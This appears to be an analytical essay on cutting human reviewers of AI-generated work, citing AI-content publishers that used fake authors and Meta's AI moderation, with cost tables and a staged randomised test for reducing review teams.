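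Brown Brothers Media buys established websites and fills them with AI-written articles. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) found that the company also used invented writers and plagiarism. In *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), Ziua News' Romanian version of the investigation, former employees said the company had laid off a strikingly large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted AI. About a dozen people remained, while the sites published many thousands of articles a month under bylines that included more than 50 fake authors.

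Those numbers don't prove that nobody read the articles. If 12 people did nothing but review for 30 hours a week, they could spend almost 19 minutes on each of 5,000 articles a month, though that is hard to believe of a team that also ran dozens of websites. The company invented the fake authors on purpose, so they weren't the kind of error a reviewer might have caught. The case is weak evidence about whether an honest publisher can manage with fewer editors.

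The Brown Brothers Media case does show that a company can attract a large audience while its readers suffer much of the harm from false information. The company said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month. A manager who looked only at the first two years of traffic would have called the cuts a success. But *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company stopped publishing after the investigation, at least for the time being.

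Clickout Media, a marketing agency, made a similar change at several gaming websites it had bought. *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the agency is believed to have dismissed up to 20 people, and that some staff had to reapply for jobs training AI "writers". Metacritic, a site that collects reviews, deleted a game review by one of the invented writers. Its policy is to cut ties with any publication that submits such reviews, pending an investigation. A publication could therefore lose a partner over one error that gets past review, and a count of corrections would not show that loss.

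### The case for a smaller team

These companies' results don't rule out cutting reviewers when agents are accurate, since review may then waste money and the reviewers' time. At an error rate of 1%, six reviewers cost $9,600 a week and catch six errors. They also wrongly reject about 40 correct items, and people who rewrite a strong AI's work can make it worse. If each mistaken rejection leads to a bad rewrite that does $100 of damage, halving the team prevents about $1,800 of damage a week. The cut then saves money if an escaped error costs less than about $2,400, compared with $1,739 without counting the prevented damage.

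The employer can also choose which items to stop checking. Suppose 5% of all items are faulty, but the safest 460 contain only five errors. If the three remaining reviewers check the other 540, only three more errors escape each week than with the full team, and the cut saves money if each escaped error costs less than $1,600. That threshold is nearly five times as high as it would be if the 460 unchecked items were chosen at random.

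An AI checker strengthens the case further. The table covers a scenario in which the checker reads all 1,000 items and catches half of the faulty ones, as in the earlier example, and three reviewers read a random 540.

| Arrangement | Escaped errors if the checker and people miss errors independently | Escaped errors if people would catch everything the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers, no AI checker | 20 | 20 |
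| Three reviewers and an AI checker | 17 | 22 |
| Six reviewers and an AI checker | 10 | 20 |

Three reviewers with a checker may do better than six without one. But a manager who introduces the checker and cuts the staff in the same month will see escaped errors fall from 20 to 17 a week, and may conclude that the three dismissed reviewers were unnecessary. With all six reviewers and the checker, only ten errors would have escaped. The cut lets through seven more errors a week, so it saves money only if each error costs less than about $700. If the reviewers would have caught everything the checker catches, the cut lets through only about two more errors a week, and it saves money if each costs less than about $2,100.

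AI can also find problems that are hard for people to spot. In Meta's early tests, one system caught twice as many posts offering sexual services as human review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another detected an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless alone. Aswad and colleagues also mention that AI spares people from seeing so much of the most disturbing material. For that kind of work, an employer should count the harm to reviewers as a reason against keeping the check.

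In a 2025 statement quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta said language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas". A result for selected areas supports cuts in those areas, but not an equal cut in every team.

Some checks are useless no matter how often the agent makes errors. If reviewers catch almost none of the errors planted in one type of output, their approval gives colleagues false confidence. The employer should first find out whether more time or better sources would help. If not, it can drop the check and spend the money elsewhere. For $4,800 a week, it might pay an engineer to fix whatever makes the agent misread dates, which could prevent more errors than three people would catch by reading drafts.

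### Costs that appear after the first few months

A month-long trial uses reviewers who learned the job before the cut. They remember that a certain council publishes its budget in thousands, or that a certain customer has unusual terms. Three people may manage well at first with that knowledge, and the loss shows only when they get a case that none of them recognises but a former colleague would have.

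The supply of experts can shrink even more slowly. Tate and Yang heard that senior reviewers are overloaded while junior colleagues lose their jobs or never get hired. When an overloaded expert resigns, the employer may promote someone less experienced, who trusts the AI more readily and approves its work faster. The records would then show an improvement in speed. An employer that expects to need expert reviewers in five years has to let some people learn the work now, including by writing some of it themselves.

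Overloaded reviewers also miss more errors. If tired reviewers catch 50% of faulty items instead of 60%, about 37 errors get through each week and the break-even loss for the cut falls from $348 to $291. Absences do more damage to a small team. When one of three reviewers is ill, the other two can check only 360 items. Gergely makes the same point about engineers and says a team needs at least six to share emergency duty properly.

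The extra errors then create work for the remaining reviewers. Six reviewers had just enough spare time to spend 40 minutes repairing each escaped error, but the remaining three have none. Each repair therefore replaces four checks, which lets more errors through and leads to more repairs. This levels off at about 386 checks and 38 escaped errors a week. The cut then saves money only if each escaped error costs less than about $261, not counting the cost of repairs.

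Slow appeals make each error more expensive. Suppose an AI moderator wrongly suspends a shop that earns $200 a day through its account. The shop loses $400 if a person answers the appeal in two days, and $4,200 if the answer takes three weeks. An employer that counts the shop's losses but calculates its break-even loss with the old response time would approve a cut that slower appeals make unprofitable.

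Repro Uncensored documented a reply in only 98 of 296 cases with a reported appeal, which suggests that some users wait a long time or get no answer. Some people may have received a reply without telling the group, and nobody knows how many of the replies came from a person. In June 2026, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta make appeals more effective and have people review the difficult ones. Meta says that people will continue to play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but this will help users only if Meta keeps enough reviewers to answer them.

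Reversing a bad cut also costs money. If hiring and training each replacement costs $20,000, replacing three reviewers costs $60,000, which is more than the cut saves in 12 weeks.

### A test to run before anyone leaves

The employer should begin with one type of output that does little harm when it is wrong and is quick to correct. It should first check that no law or contract requires review of that output. Then, while all six reviewers still have their jobs, it should randomly assign each item of that type to be reviewed or published without review, because a manager who picks the items will probably leave the easy ones unreviewed.

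After release, a specialist examines items from both groups without knowing which group each item came from. The specialist counts and corrects material errors, including any that a reviewer introduced. If 5% of items are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, about 2% of items in the reviewed group will still contain errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 2%, the employer needs about 600 items in each group. At 18 minutes an item, checking them takes 360 hours and costs $19,200, which equals four weeks of the planned saving. If only 1% of items were faulty, the employer would need about 3,000 in each group, because there would be so few errors to compare.

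Suppose the specialist finds 30 errors in the 600 unread items and 12 in the 600 reviewed ones. Review prevented errors in 3% of items, and allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 1% and 5%. If an escaped error costs $100, then even at 5% a check saves only about $5, less than the $8.89 it costs, so the employer can stop checking these items. If an error costs $200, a check could save about $10 at 5%, so the employer should collect more evidence before deciding. The specialist will miss some errors too, so the employer should plant a few and adjust the results for the share missed.

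The employer can then reduce the team one person at a time. The first departure reduces the amount of reviewing much less than the others, because the remaining five can use the team's spare hours. The table uses the original case, where reviewers choose items at random and 5% of items are faulty.

| Reviewers | Items checked per week | Escaped errors per week | The latest cut pays if an error costs less than |
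|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 20 | – |
| 5 | 900 | 23 | $533 |
| 4 | 720 | 28 | $296 |
| 3 | 540 | 34 | $296 |

If an escaped error costs $320, cutting three reviewers at once looks worthwhile because that is below the average threshold of $348. The cut would save about $380 a week after counting the extra errors, but cutting only one reviewer would save $640. An employer that considers only the three-person cut would dismiss two people whose work is worth more than their wages.

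The first reviewer taken off the queue should stay at the company for now and use the freed 30 hours a week to check 100 released items for 18 minutes each. Because the reviewer's job may depend on finding errors, a specialist should confirm each error the reviewer reports. This first stage saves no wages, but the employer learns which errors the smaller team misses and can still undo the change the next morning.

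Before the stage begins, the employer should write down what result would lead it to restore the reviewer. With five reviewers, about 2.3% of released items are expected to contain an error, so a sample of 800 items over eight weeks should include about 18 faulty ones. The employer might decide to restore the sixth reviewer if the sample includes 30 or more. If the error rate were 2.3%, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the rate had nearly doubled to 4.5%, the sample would reach 30 about 87% of the time. The employer should also stop the cut if it finds one very serious error, whatever the count.

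A second limit should cover appeals and complaints, for example that a person answers nine in ten within two working days. Someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the saving should decide whether either limit has been reached. The employer shouldn't change the agent or add an AI checker during the stage, because then it won't know what caused the result.

Meta's plan also had stages, and the six months between them gave it time to call off the second. But it had set the timing in advance, and it has never said publicly what result would have led it to go ahead. An employer should begin each stage only if the previous one has stayed within its limits, and should keep checking for at least six months after the final stage, since lost expertise takes longer than eight weeks to show. Until those checks end, it should keep the money for the reviewers' wages in the budget. If a limit is reached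 after the employer has spent that money or dismissed the reviewers, it will first have to look for new ones.
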